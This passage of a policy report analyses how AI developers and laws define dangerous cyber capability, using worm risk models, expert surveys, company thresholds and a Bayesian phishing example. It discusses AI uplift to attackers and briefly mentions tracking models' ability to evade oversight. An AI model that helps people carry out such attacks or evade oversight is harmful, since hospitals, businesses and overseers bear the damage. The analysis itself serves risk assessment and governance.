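If both sides search so little that p is 5%, attackers get in about 39% of the time. If better tools raise p to 50% for both, that rises to about 94%, because attackers find several flaws and defenders have probably missed at least one of them. If p reaches 99%, the attackers' chance falls to about 9%, because hardly any flaws remain for them to use.

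AI that makes it easier for everyone to search for flaws could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, even if both have the same tools. This result assumes that new code adds no flaws and that hospitals install fixes immediately, and neither is true in practice. Defenders do better than in the example if both sides use similar AI tools and find the same flaws at the same time. Halstead and Righetti think automation might increase this overlap, but that differences in models, prompts and supporting software might reduce it.

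Nobody knows how far along this curve the world's software is, and different programs are probably at different points. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that decades of human and automated review had missed. Finds like this suggest that even well-examined programs still contain many flaws that better tools could find. If so, attackers may continue to gain for some time.

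### Is a shared skill dangerous only during a transition?

If more searching eventually favours defenders, skill at finding flaws might be dangerous only until defenders catch up. Halstead and Righetti think this is plausible for worms. They expect a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws to raise the risk for two weeks to three months, because AI speeds up writing exploits and patches more than it speeds up installing patches. Defenders can also search new software for flaws before they release it, and might start to benefit after six to twelve months, as that software replaces older versions. Halstead and Righetti consider the longer-term effect ambiguous.

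Developers keep releasing better models, though. If each one opens a three-month window for attackers and a new one comes out every two months, the windows overlap and the transition continues until further improvements stop revealing many new flaws.

The transition also ends at different times for different targets. Halstead and Righetti follow the researcher Rebecca Slayton in treating the offence-defence balance as a relationship between particular attackers and defenders, not a feature of cyberspace in general. A phone that updates itself overnight may be safe within days. A hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business may never get a patch, however good defensive tools become, because no one is investing in its defence. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary, the NCSC warns that poorly secured organisations are falling further behind those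 that use AI for defence.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argued that new technologies seldom shift the balance between offence and defence, and cited a long-run graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear trend. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, O'Keefe agreed that the lack of a trend suggests some kind of stability, but objected that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For instance, a country that can easily conquer its neighbour may do so with few deaths. Even a balance that is stable over centuries could still favour attackers for several years.

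The idea of a dangerous transition period applies best to bug-finding, because defenders can use the results to remove flaws permanently. It applies much less well to skills such as staying hidden in a network or destroying data, since most defenders have little use for them. A developer can shorten the dangerous period for bug-finding by giving defenders access first, so the danger of this capability depends partly on the timing of its release.

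### A risk model of AI-assisted worms

One such danger is a worm that encrypts, wipes or corrupts data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread well beyond it, did about $10 billion in damage. They think either worm could have done around $100 billion in damage with modest changes.

They identified writing what they call "elite exploits" as the main obstacle to building such a worm. An elite exploit lets an attacker run any instructions on a remote machine with at least an administrator's privileges, requires no action from the victim, and works on more than ten million systems. The history of the two worms supports this. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and attackers used them in both worms within two months,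 so the rest of the work took them little time.

The ability to write such exploits is probably the best candidate for a cyber skill that is dangerous in almost any setting. But the definition of such an exploit includes how many systems it works on, which is a fact about the world.

The risk model has five steps:

1. For each of the five classes of attacker, estimate the capability, meaning the chance that an attacker in that class could launch a worm within the next year.
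2. Estimate the willingness, meaning the chance that at least one attacker in the class would launch a worm if able.
3. Multiply the two to get p, the chance of an attack from that class, and combine the classes: P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).
4. Multiply the result by the damage that a major worm would do.
5. Repeat the calculation on the assumption that AI helps attackers, and subtract the original figure.

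Suppose, using invented numbers, that classes 4 and 5 each have a 5% chance of attacking in a given year and the other classes have none. The overall chance of an attack is then about 10%, and if a worm would cost $20 billion, the expected damage is about $2 billion a year. If AI raises class 2's chance from zero to 20%, the overall chance rises to about 28% and the expected damage to about $5.6 billion a year, so AI adds about $3.6 billion a year.

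For the AI scenario, Halstead and Righetti assumed that a study had found that AI enabled a quarter of class 2 attackers to write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. They also assumed that the AI model had public weights and no safeguards. They made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The risk model implied that AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm alone. The respondents also estimated the risk directly, without using the risk model.

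| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | In the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Only 21 people answered the first round, eight of them experts. Without further AI progress, the estimated totals were $10 billion and $15 billion, which Halstead and Righetti themselves find implausible because they are about ten times an estimate based on past worms. The increases are probably more trustworthy than the totals, since the results from both groups and both methods suggest that this one skill would multiply the risk several times.

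The model may underestimate the danger from large classes of attackers. It assumes that everyone in a class has the same capability, so a 25% capability means a 25% chance that the whole class can launch a worm. If each class 2 attacker instead had an independent 25% chance of being able to launch one, and only five were willing to try, the chance that at least one of them could would be about 76%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate estimate of the number of attackers might have improved the model.

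The median respondent in each group thought that the same capability would carry a lower risk of a $10 billion worm if companies kept the weights private and added safeguards, or if they gave selected defenders a four-month head start before publishing the weights. Many doubted that four months would be enough, and respondents disagreed widely about the size of both effects.

The survey took place before Mythos, when models were still poor at writing exploits. The median expert expected the AI scenario in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos, with public weights and no safeguards, would already meet their definition.

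### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

The attacks that the NCSC described in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November 2026, required no elite exploits. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems among them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, originally built for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run.

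This finding is a problem for any definition that counts a cyber capability as dangerous only if it makes new kinds of attack possible. Suppose an attacker has $10,000 to spend and succeeds against 1% of the organisations they target. At $1,000 per attempt, they can target ten organisations and expect 0.1 victims. At $10 per attempt, they can target 1,000 and expect ten victims. The expected number of victims is a hundred times higher, even though the attacker has learned no new technique and each organisation is no easier to break into.

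OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "net new" avoids this problem if the company applies it as written, because a harm's scale or cost can make it count as new. A stricter test that counted only unknown flaws or new techniques would miss the autumn's attacks.

The NCSC's sample probably overrepresents clumsy attacks, because the agency said that these tools are noisy and easy to detect. Someone quietly using an unknown flaw might not appear in it. The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The same tools may therefore add little danger for a well-run bank but a great deal for a hospital that still uses a default password.

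A week later, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network in which the designers had planted no flaw. To cover both this ability and the autumn's cheap attacks, a definition of dangerous capability has to include what a model makes newly possible and how many more times it lets attackers try what was already possible.

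## The thresholds that companies and laws have written

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments could define their thresholds almost however they liked. The Frontier Model Forum sorts thresholds into four types. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure, but more computing does not always mean more danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm, which developers cannot yet estimate reliably. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. An outcome threshold is defined by a harmful event and how much the model contributes to it.

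Most companies use capability thresholds for cyber risk. These track danger better than thresholds based on computing power, and they are easier to test than thresholds based on direct estimates of risk.

### What the companies wrote

The table paraphrases the main cyber thresholds of six developers.

| Company and level | A model reaches the threshold if it... | Date of wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating end-to-end attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | April 2025 |
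| OpenAI, Critical | can, with tools but no human help, find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them; or can devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack on hardened targets from a general goal | April 2025 |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware or running large, stealthy intrusions | May 2025, since replaced |
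| Meta (three outcomes) | breaks into a company network protected to best-practice standards, automatically and end to end; or finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them; or causes widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud | January 2026 |
| Microsoft, High | meaningfully helps someone of low to medium skill to create and carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits | January 2026 |
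| Microsoft, Critical | meaningfully helps a low-skilled person to find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to use new and effective strategies against hardened targets | January 2026 |
| Amazon, Critical | gives a moderately skilled person material help, beyond public research and tools, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their development and exploitation | January 2026 |

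For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the date is that of the Forum's comparison, not of the policy itself.

Google did not change its cyber wording in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In a note, Google defines "additional" harm as harm beyond a baseline without generative AI, so a rival's model cannot raise the baseline. The new version also introduced lower "tracked" levels, which catch significant risks before they become severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher, points out that Google created these levels only for weapons such as chemical and biological ones and for a model's ability to evade oversight, so cyber still has a single level.

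Anthropic's wording is mostly of historical interest, because in February 2026 the company replaced the policy with what Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite. It had revised the new policy three times by the end of May. The new policy relies on published reports that estimate risk across all the company's deployed models. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance, with risk tiers for cyber attacks that take account of novelty, persistence and the degree of automation.

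OpenAI still uses its April 2025 thresholds. Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that in November 2026 the company rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, as Critical, and that it had rated the model's predecessor as High. OpenAI (2026) wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework's upper two cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

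Some developers have no cyber threshold. Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse, and that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without specifying a threshold. They list two smaller developers, Magic and G42, among those that define a threshold by capability.

### Where the wordings differ

Microsoft and Amazon specify whose skill the model must raise. Amazon's moderately skilled person is someone with, for example, an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta mention no particular user in the thresholds above, though the middle tier of OpenAI's governance framework refers to uplift for "small organizations". To test a model against Amazon's threshold, a developer has to know what a moderately skilled person could do without the model, whereas it can test for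 OpenAI's Critical level by giving a model tools and a target and letting it work without human help.

The Forum observes that company frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. It considers what a model does for experts, so it could cover a case like the earlier attack on a payment network, where most of the extra damage came from experts.

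According to the Forum, nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker of danger, but most do not require it. Anthropic, and Microsoft at its High level, list it only as an example of how a model could reach the threshold, and Google does not mention it. Amazon does require new vulnerabilities. Meta requires zero-days for one of its three outcomes, and OpenAI for one of the two routes to Critical. OpenAI's High level refers instead to "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which could include old ones that many hospitals have not patched. That wording fits the attacks of autumn 2026 better than Amazon's threshold does, because the NCSC found no new weaknesses in those attacks.

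The thresholds also differ in how well protected the target must be. In Meta's, the target is a corporate network that is fully patched and uses multi-factor authentication, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. OpenAI distinguishes "reasonably hardened" targets at the High level from "hardened" ones at Critical, and Google and Amazon do not specify a level of protection. The Forum finds little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. Breaking into a well-protected target is more impressive, but a threshold that requires it can exclude serious harm. For example, a model that could break into every poorly secured hospital in a country, and nothing else, would not produce Meta's first outcome.

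The thresholds differ most on automation. OpenAI's Critical level and two of Meta's outcomes require a model to act largely by itself, and Amazon requires it to automate part of the work. Microsoft's two levels and Google's single level do not require automation, and Anthropic's wording accepts either automation or significant help to a person. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might make human attackers vastly more effective before it automates their work, so a model could be frightening without reaching OpenAI's High level.

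Meta's thresholds are outcomes, so they depend on the world as well as on the model. For example, a model that needs a week to find and exploit a flaw in a popular program meets Meta's second condition if the program's makers usually take a month to find and fix such flaws, but not if they usually do so within five days. Google's threshold refers to expected harm, so Google has to estimate much more than what its model can do, even though the threshold looks like a statement of ability and the Forum classifies it as one.

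### Two recurring tests

Despite these differences, the Forum sees an "emerging consensus" around two tests. The first, non-expert uplift, is whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The help can be specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions, as long as it meaningfully reduces the expertise, money or time an attack takes. The second, autonomous end-to-end attack, is whether a model can complete every stage of an attack without human help.

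Non-expert uplift is a concern because it increases the number of people who can attack, and autonomy is a concern because it removes a limit on how much each of them can do. An attack that a person runs must wait while that person sleeps or deals with another victim. The Forum warns that autonomous systems could run continuously against many targets at once and overwhelm human defenders.

A model can pass the uplift test and fail the autonomy test. It might explain each step to a novice who types every command, but lose track of the task if left alone. The opposite is less likely, since a model that needs only a goal is easy for a novice to use. It could still happen if the model works only inside complicated software that an expert has to build, like the software the Chinese espionage group wrote in 2025. In most cases, though, a developer that tests only for autonomy will add safeguards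 later than one that also tests for uplift.

The companies agree less than the word "consensus" suggests. Of the thresholds in the table, only Microsoft's clearly describes non-expert uplift, though Amazon's comes close. Only OpenAI's and Meta's clearly describe an autonomous end-to-end attack. Anthropic's and Google's are broad enough to include both but require neither. The Forum compared its own members' policies and listed only the thresholds on which it saw consensus, so its comparison probably makes the policies look more alike than they are.

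The Forum is more cautious about how a developer should decide that a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests checking whether the model does significantly better than other available resources at five tasks: planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a network, and attacking a hardened target by itself. It advises against relying on any single result and says nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. It also leaves open whether a little help to many novices should count the same as a lot of help to one attacker.

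### How much harm counts

Several companies and laws also set a harm floor, the smallest amount of harm that they treat as severe or catastrophic.

| Source of the floor | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
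| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion in damage |
| EU Code of Practice, "cyber offence" | No figure | No figure |

The WannaCry and NotPetya worms show how far apart these thresholds are. WannaCry caused roughly $1 billion in damage, which is close to the thresholds in California's law and xAI's policy. NotPetya caused roughly $10 billion, which is well above them. On cost alone, neither would count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars.

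The thresholds also differ in the kind of loss they count. SB 53, the 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, counts damage to property or loss of it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts economic damage, which would include the income a hospital loses while its operating theatres are shut. A court might have to decide whether that income is also lost "property" under SB 53.

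California's law and OpenAI's governance framework both count the harm from a single incident. If criminals used a model to break into 1,000 hospitals separately and caused $5 million in damage at each, the total would be $5 billion, but no single break-in would come near the threshold. A worm that did the same total damage would exceed it. This rule therefore fits worms and attacks on power grids better than the cheap, repeated attacks that the NCSC described in November.

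SB 53 also requires that the model cause or contribute to the harm in one of a few listed ways. The one that mentions cyberattacks covers only conduct by the model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used a model as an adviser and directed each step of a deadly attack on a hospital, the attack would probably fall outside that definition, however many people died. In this respect, the law adopts the autonomy test and leaves out non-expert uplift.

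The EU Code of Practice takes almost the opposite approach, describing cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems. A model can create that risk by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact of their operations, for example through automated vulnerability discovery. OpenAI's governance framework uses nearly the same words. The Code's definition covers both novices and experts and does not require the model to act alone. It sets no minimum for deaths or damage, but the attacks must be large in scale.

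The dollar floors in OpenAI's two documents are at least a hundredfold apart, yet the top two cyber tiers describe almost exactly the same abilities. This suggests that a lower floor does not lead to a stricter capability threshold. OpenAI may think that any model capable of a billion-dollar attack could also cause one a hundred times as large. A simpler explanation is that the floors have little effect on where the capability thresholds fall. OpenAI uses the floors to help choose which categories of risk to track, and its staff then judge separately what level of ability would be worrying.

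### What depends on each definition

OpenAI's policy requires the company to act earlier on a Critical model than on a High one. OpenAI treats High as an increase in existing kinds of severe risk and Critical as the start of a new kind. Before it releases a High model to outsiders, it must have safeguards against misuse. It must also secure the model's weights and, before large-scale use inside the company, add safeguards in case the model acts against its developers' wishes. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, even if it has no plans to release the model.

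Google's threshold restricts development less. Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level, and when a model reaches it, Google assesses the model more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, Google must make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it externally. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, so it may keep developing the model and using it internally without them. Google may also consider other companies' public models, which its baseline leaves out. If one is equally capable and less well protected, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk.

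Google also recommends how well developers should protect the weights of a model at this level. In April 2026 it raised that recommendation to Security Level 2+, which adds measures against disloyal employees and well-resourced criminal groups. It recognises that powerful states might want to steal such a model but thinks stronger security is probably unwarranted, because defenders could automate their own work in response and the extra protection would slow innovation. Google expects its recommendation to do much good only if the whole industry follows it.

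Microsoft uses four levels, from Low to Critical, which let it detect rising risk early. A Medium model can partly automate tasks such as choosing phishing targets but cannot carry out the attack. The Forum says companies with several levels can take precautions well before a risk becomes intolerable, while a company with only one level needs another way to do so.

The legal definitions mainly determine what companies must examine and disclose. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework need not cover dangers outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A company that signs the EU Code must assess its most capable models for cyber offence risk, decide how much risk is acceptable and reduce the risk to that level. The European definition is broader, so it puts more kinds of cyber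 assistance under review than the Californian one does. OpenAI, which wrote its governance framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the Code, says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high.

### One model under ten definitions

Suppose a company trains a model that is good at reading code. A recent computer science graduate with some knowledge of security wants to find new flaws in programs like the hospital's file program. The model cuts the cost of finding each flaw, in time and tools, from about $50,000 to $10,000. She still has to choose which parts of the program to examine, check the model's suggestions and write the exploit herself, because the model cannot run an attack alone.

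| Definition | Does the model cross it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, High | Probably | It helps a person of low to medium skill, and automation is unnecessary |
| Anthropic, 2025 wording | Probably | Enhancing attacks is enough |
| EU Code, cyber offence | Probably | It lowers the barriers for attackers |
| OpenAI, High | Unclear | The wording may or may not require automation |
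| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Unclear | The answer depends on the expected harm |
| Microsoft, Critical | Probably not | The graduate is not low-skilled, and nothing suggests a large benefit to experts |
| Amazon, Critical | No | The model does not automate exploitation |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | A person has to guide it |
| Meta's three outcomes | No | It neither automates attacks nor enables large-scale fraud |
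| California's SB 53 | No | A person directs the attack |

The three "probably" verdicts assume that finding flaws was what held the graduate back. If she could not have written a reliable exploit, finding flaws more cheaply would not help her carry out a destructive attack, and Microsoft could reasonably rate the model below High. The verdicts also assume that a fivefold saving is "meaningful" or "significant", and none of the three definitions settles whether it is.

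A model reaches OpenAI's High level by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including" by automating them. The word "including" leaves it unclear whether other ways of removing bottlenecks count. A model that cuts the cost of finding flaws to a fifth could well qualify if automation is only an example, but not if the listed examples are the only routes, as the critic quoted earlier reads them. OpenAI might choose the stricter reading because it is easier to test.

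Applying Google's threshold requires an estimate of the harm. Suppose 100 criminals with the graduate's skills each spend $50,000 a year, and together they find 100 flaws a year without the model and 500 with it. If each of the extra 400 flaws has a 1% chance of leading to a hospital break-in that costs $5 million, the model adds $20 million a year in expected damage, which hardly seems severe. But if each extra flaw also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a $10 billion worm, the model adds another $4 billion a year. Google does not say what amount is severe, and nobody knows the chance of a worm.

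The model falls below Amazon's threshold but meets some of its conditions, because the graduate has roughly the right level of skill and the flaws she finds are new. If those flaws are also valuable and other public tools could not have found them as cheaply, the only condition the model fails is automating their exploitation. It probably passes the Forum's test of non-expert uplift but certainly fails its test of autonomy.

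Now suppose an update lets the model write the exploits and carry out whole attacks on reasonably hardened networks, while the graduate only chooses the targets. The model would reach OpenAI's High level on either reading and very probably Amazon's threshold. It would produce Meta's first outcome only if those networks are protected to Meta's higher standard. Whether it meets California's definition depends on whether choosing a target counts as meaningful human oversight.

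## Vague words, cut-offs and probabilities

Under several of the ten definitions, it is unclear whether the model that helps a graduate find flaws counts as dangerous. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty in its definition by stating whether a model can reach its High level only in the ways it lists. It is harder to say when help becomes "significant", how much harm a model would do, or how much harm is too much.

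These three harder problems are examples of vagueness, missing knowledge and conflicting values. Clearer definitions help with each to a different extent.

### Fifty thousand models, each a dollar better

A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. Some cases are borderline only because people lack information. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. In other cases, no inquiry could settle the question, because the word's meaning is incomplete. For example, no experiment could establish the smallest number of grains that make a heap.

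"Significant" help has the same problem. Suppose it costs the graduate $50,000 to find a flaw, and there are 50,000 models, the first of which saves her $1, the second $2, and so on. Saving $1 is not significant help, and it seems absurd that one more dollar could make insignificant help significant. But together these claims imply that even the last model, which saves her the full $50,000, is not significant help. This is the sorites paradox. One of the extra dollars must make the difference, but no amount of testing would reveal which one.

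The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains that such a series must be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. The models in the example can be ordered this way because they differ only in cost, but real models differ in many skills at once. If one model is better at finding flaws and another at staying hidden in a network, a company that has fixed a cut-off for cost still has to decide how much stealth should count.

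Some researchers replace the sharp boundary of a vague word with a curve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with the word "tall", using a threshold that varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 185 cm then has about an 84% chance of exceeding the threshold, and a man of 175 cm about a 16% chance. A similar curve for "significant help" would describe how people use the phrase, not the chance that a model's help leads to a break-in.

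### Would agreement on the facts be enough?

If vagueness were the only problem, people would agree about clear cases, hesitate over borderline ones, and mostly accept any sensible cut-off. The dispute over qualifiers fits this pattern quite well. Hardly anyone would call a one-dollar saving significant, or deny that a model that breaks into hardened networks by itself is a great help to attackers.

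Much of the cyber dispute seems to come from missing knowledge, in which case opinions would converge as evidence came in. In the survey about computer worms, the typical expert thought a $10 billion worm much more likely than the typical superforecaster did. Some years of good data on attacks might close that gap, but a clearer definition of "worm" would help little.

People who agree on both definitions and facts can still disagree because their values conflict. Suppose everyone accepted that releasing a model would cause 40 extra break-ins at hospitals each year and prevent 60 at shops. People who simply count break-ins would release it, but others would refuse because they think patients should not bear a risk for the benefit of shopkeepers. The argument after the Hugging Face break-in was somewhat like this, because David Sacks and Hugging Face drew different lessons from the same blocked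 requests. They may also have disagreed about facts, such as how much the restrictions slow attackers down.

### An essentially contested concept?

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes about words never end even though every side has respectable arguments. One of his examples is democracy. Some people think it is mainly the power of a majority to remove a government, others equal access to office, and others citizens' continuous participation in politics. Each matters to some degree, but people rank them differently, and no general principle settles which ranking is right.

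Gallie set out seven conditions for such a concept. "Dangerous cyber capability" meets some of them.

| Gallie's condition | Does "dangerous cyber capability" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits somebody with a valued achievement | Not strictly, since "dangerous" is a warning, though it does express a judgement of value |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes: finding flaws, writing exploits, staying hidden, working without help |
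| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes: Microsoft stresses help to the unskilled, and Meta stresses automation |
| What counts can change unpredictably with circumstances | Yes: finding Log4Shell was alarming in 2021 and is routine now |
| Users know that others apply the word differently, and defend their own use | Sometimes, as when Anthropic disputed the government's order in June 2026 |
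| All users accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful: people often cite worms such as NotPetya, but no definition takes them as its model |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop what the example achieved | Doubtful: competing companies might equally well weaken one another's thresholds |

Gallie admitted that his examples did not fit the conditions perfectly, so a partial match is no surprise. But he used the last two conditions to separate essentially contested concepts from confused ones, where people use one word for two things and only need to tell them apart. Part of the cyber dispute is confused in this way. A developer who says its model adds little danger and a government that says the model is dangerous may both be right, if the developer means marginal risk and the government means total risk. Using two terms would end that argument, but it would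 not settle how much weight to give novices, experts, hospitals and the security contractors whom safeguards obstruct.

Gallie noted that in practical life people usually blame conflicting interests when such disputes persist. The companies that write the thresholds also sell the models, and a threshold that mentions only "significant" help leaves a company free to decide later what the word meant.

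### Qualifiers and cut-offs

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the companies' cyber thresholds and objected to the use of "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably" without clear definitions. Two evaluators could read the same test results and reach opposite verdicts. A company could also relax its standard over the years without changing the wording of its policy.

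They also found that the scope of many thresholds is unclear. For example, a threshold for automated attacks on hardened targets may not specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. A company that tests only with novices will probably underestimate the danger from experts.

Jackson and colleagues also criticized the focus on novel attacks. Meta's threshold is breaking into a fully patched network, which they considered unlikely but very harmful. They worried that companies watching for such events would miss gradual improvements in ordinary techniques. The NCSC's account of autumn 2026, when cheap AI tools exploited old weaknesses, supports this concern. Jackson and colleagues recommend splitting each threshold into parts that developers can monitor separately and connecting each part to several kinds of attack.

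Jackson and colleagues also object that companies treat a model as risky above a fixed level of ability and safe below it. A model with a 51% chance of completing some attack is hardly more worrying than one with a 49% chance, and tests are rarely accurate enough to tell the two apart. But a company must either release a model or hold it back, so it needs a cut-off. The criticism is most persuasive as advice to keep the estimate separate from the decision. If a company publishes its estimate and the uncertainty around it, outsiders can see how close the model came to the cut-off.

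### Tenfold, a month, twofold

Some companies have tried to replace the qualifiers with numbers. Magic, a small developer, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in what it costs a malicious expert to discover new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Even if the graduate were an expert, her model would fall short because it cuts the cost from $50,000 to $10,000, and it would need to reach $5,000 to qualify. This is much clearer than "significant", but another part of the same threshold depends on whether a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

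Meta's scenario for zero-days covers flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. This gives evaluators something to measure, but nobody knows how long a team would have needed to find a flaw that no team looked for. A flaw's age is a poor guide, since it can survive for decades because it is well hidden or because the program is so dull that few people examined it. The scenario also sets vaguer conditions, requiring the attack to cost "significantly less" than it would on the black market, take a "short amount of time", or both.

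OpenAI's 2023 draft framework included a test of whether a model more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, measured by time saved. OpenAI later dropped the test, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. The test could overstate a model's effect on a whole operation. If a task takes 10 hours of a 50-hour operation, halving that time shortens the operation by only 10%. The test could also miss a model that saves an expert no time but lets a beginner do something they couldn't do before.

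"Dangerous" has no true boundary, so none of these numbers can mark one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a more precise definition of a vague word by how simple it is, how well it preserves the clear cases, and how useful it is. Magic's tenfold rule is simple, and OpenAI's twofold rule was about as simple, but the twofold rule would probably have counted some clearly harmless tools as dangerous, since ordinary software can also double the speed of a tedious task.

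### A small network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the chance of harm with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. To build one, a developer breaks a threshold into its elements, and the elements into variables with a few possible states each. The developer then draws the arrows and uses test results, records of attacks and expert opinion to assign each state a probability. Software combines these into a probability for the final outcome and updates it when new evidence arrives.

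They illustrate the method with phishing. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email, and the variables include the model's command of language, the credibility of the message, the type of attacker, and how well defenders detect messages and adapt. They also collected evidence that could supply the probabilities. In one 2024 experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in personalised messages that an AI system had researched and written by itself. Messages from human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. A network can include both findings, whereas a threshold for skill at writing phishing messages would reflect only the first.

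Jackson and colleagues offer their network as an illustration and do not estimate real risk. The simpler network below models a single email to a hospital employee and uses invented numbers.

| Variable | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model writes as well as an expert | 60% |
| The email is convincing | 90% if the model writes that well, 30% if not |
| The email gets past the hospital's filter | 50% if convincing, 10% if not |
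| The employee opens the malicious file, once the email arrives | 40% if convincing, 10% if not |

The chance that the email is convincing is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. A convincing email succeeds 20% of the time, because it must get past the filter (50%) and then persuade the employee (40%). An unconvincing one succeeds 1% of the time. The overall chance of success is therefore:

P(success) = 0.66 × 0.20 + 0.34 × 0.01 ≈ 13.5%

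The figure rises to about 18% if further tests prove that the model writes as well as an expert, and falls to about 7% if they prove that it does not. The network also works backwards from effects to causes. If an employee opens the file, the probability that the model writes at expert level rises from 60% to about 80%, because the employee is more likely to open it if the model writes well.

The developer can also find out which changes matter most. If the hospital installs a filter that lets through only 20% of convincing emails, the overall chance of success falls from 13.5% to 5.6%, even though the model is the same.

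If the developer's rule is to add safeguards once the chance of success exceeds 15%, the model starts below the line and crosses it when the tests confirm its skill. The rule still has a cut-off, which somebody had to choose. Jackson and colleagues accept this and call the point at which risk becomes intolerable a "societal, not statistical" question. They add that the people at risk, here including the hospital's patients, usually have little say in the answer. They also concede that their own sample threshold, which includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", keeps some of the faults they criticise in others.

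### Nine models with real estimates

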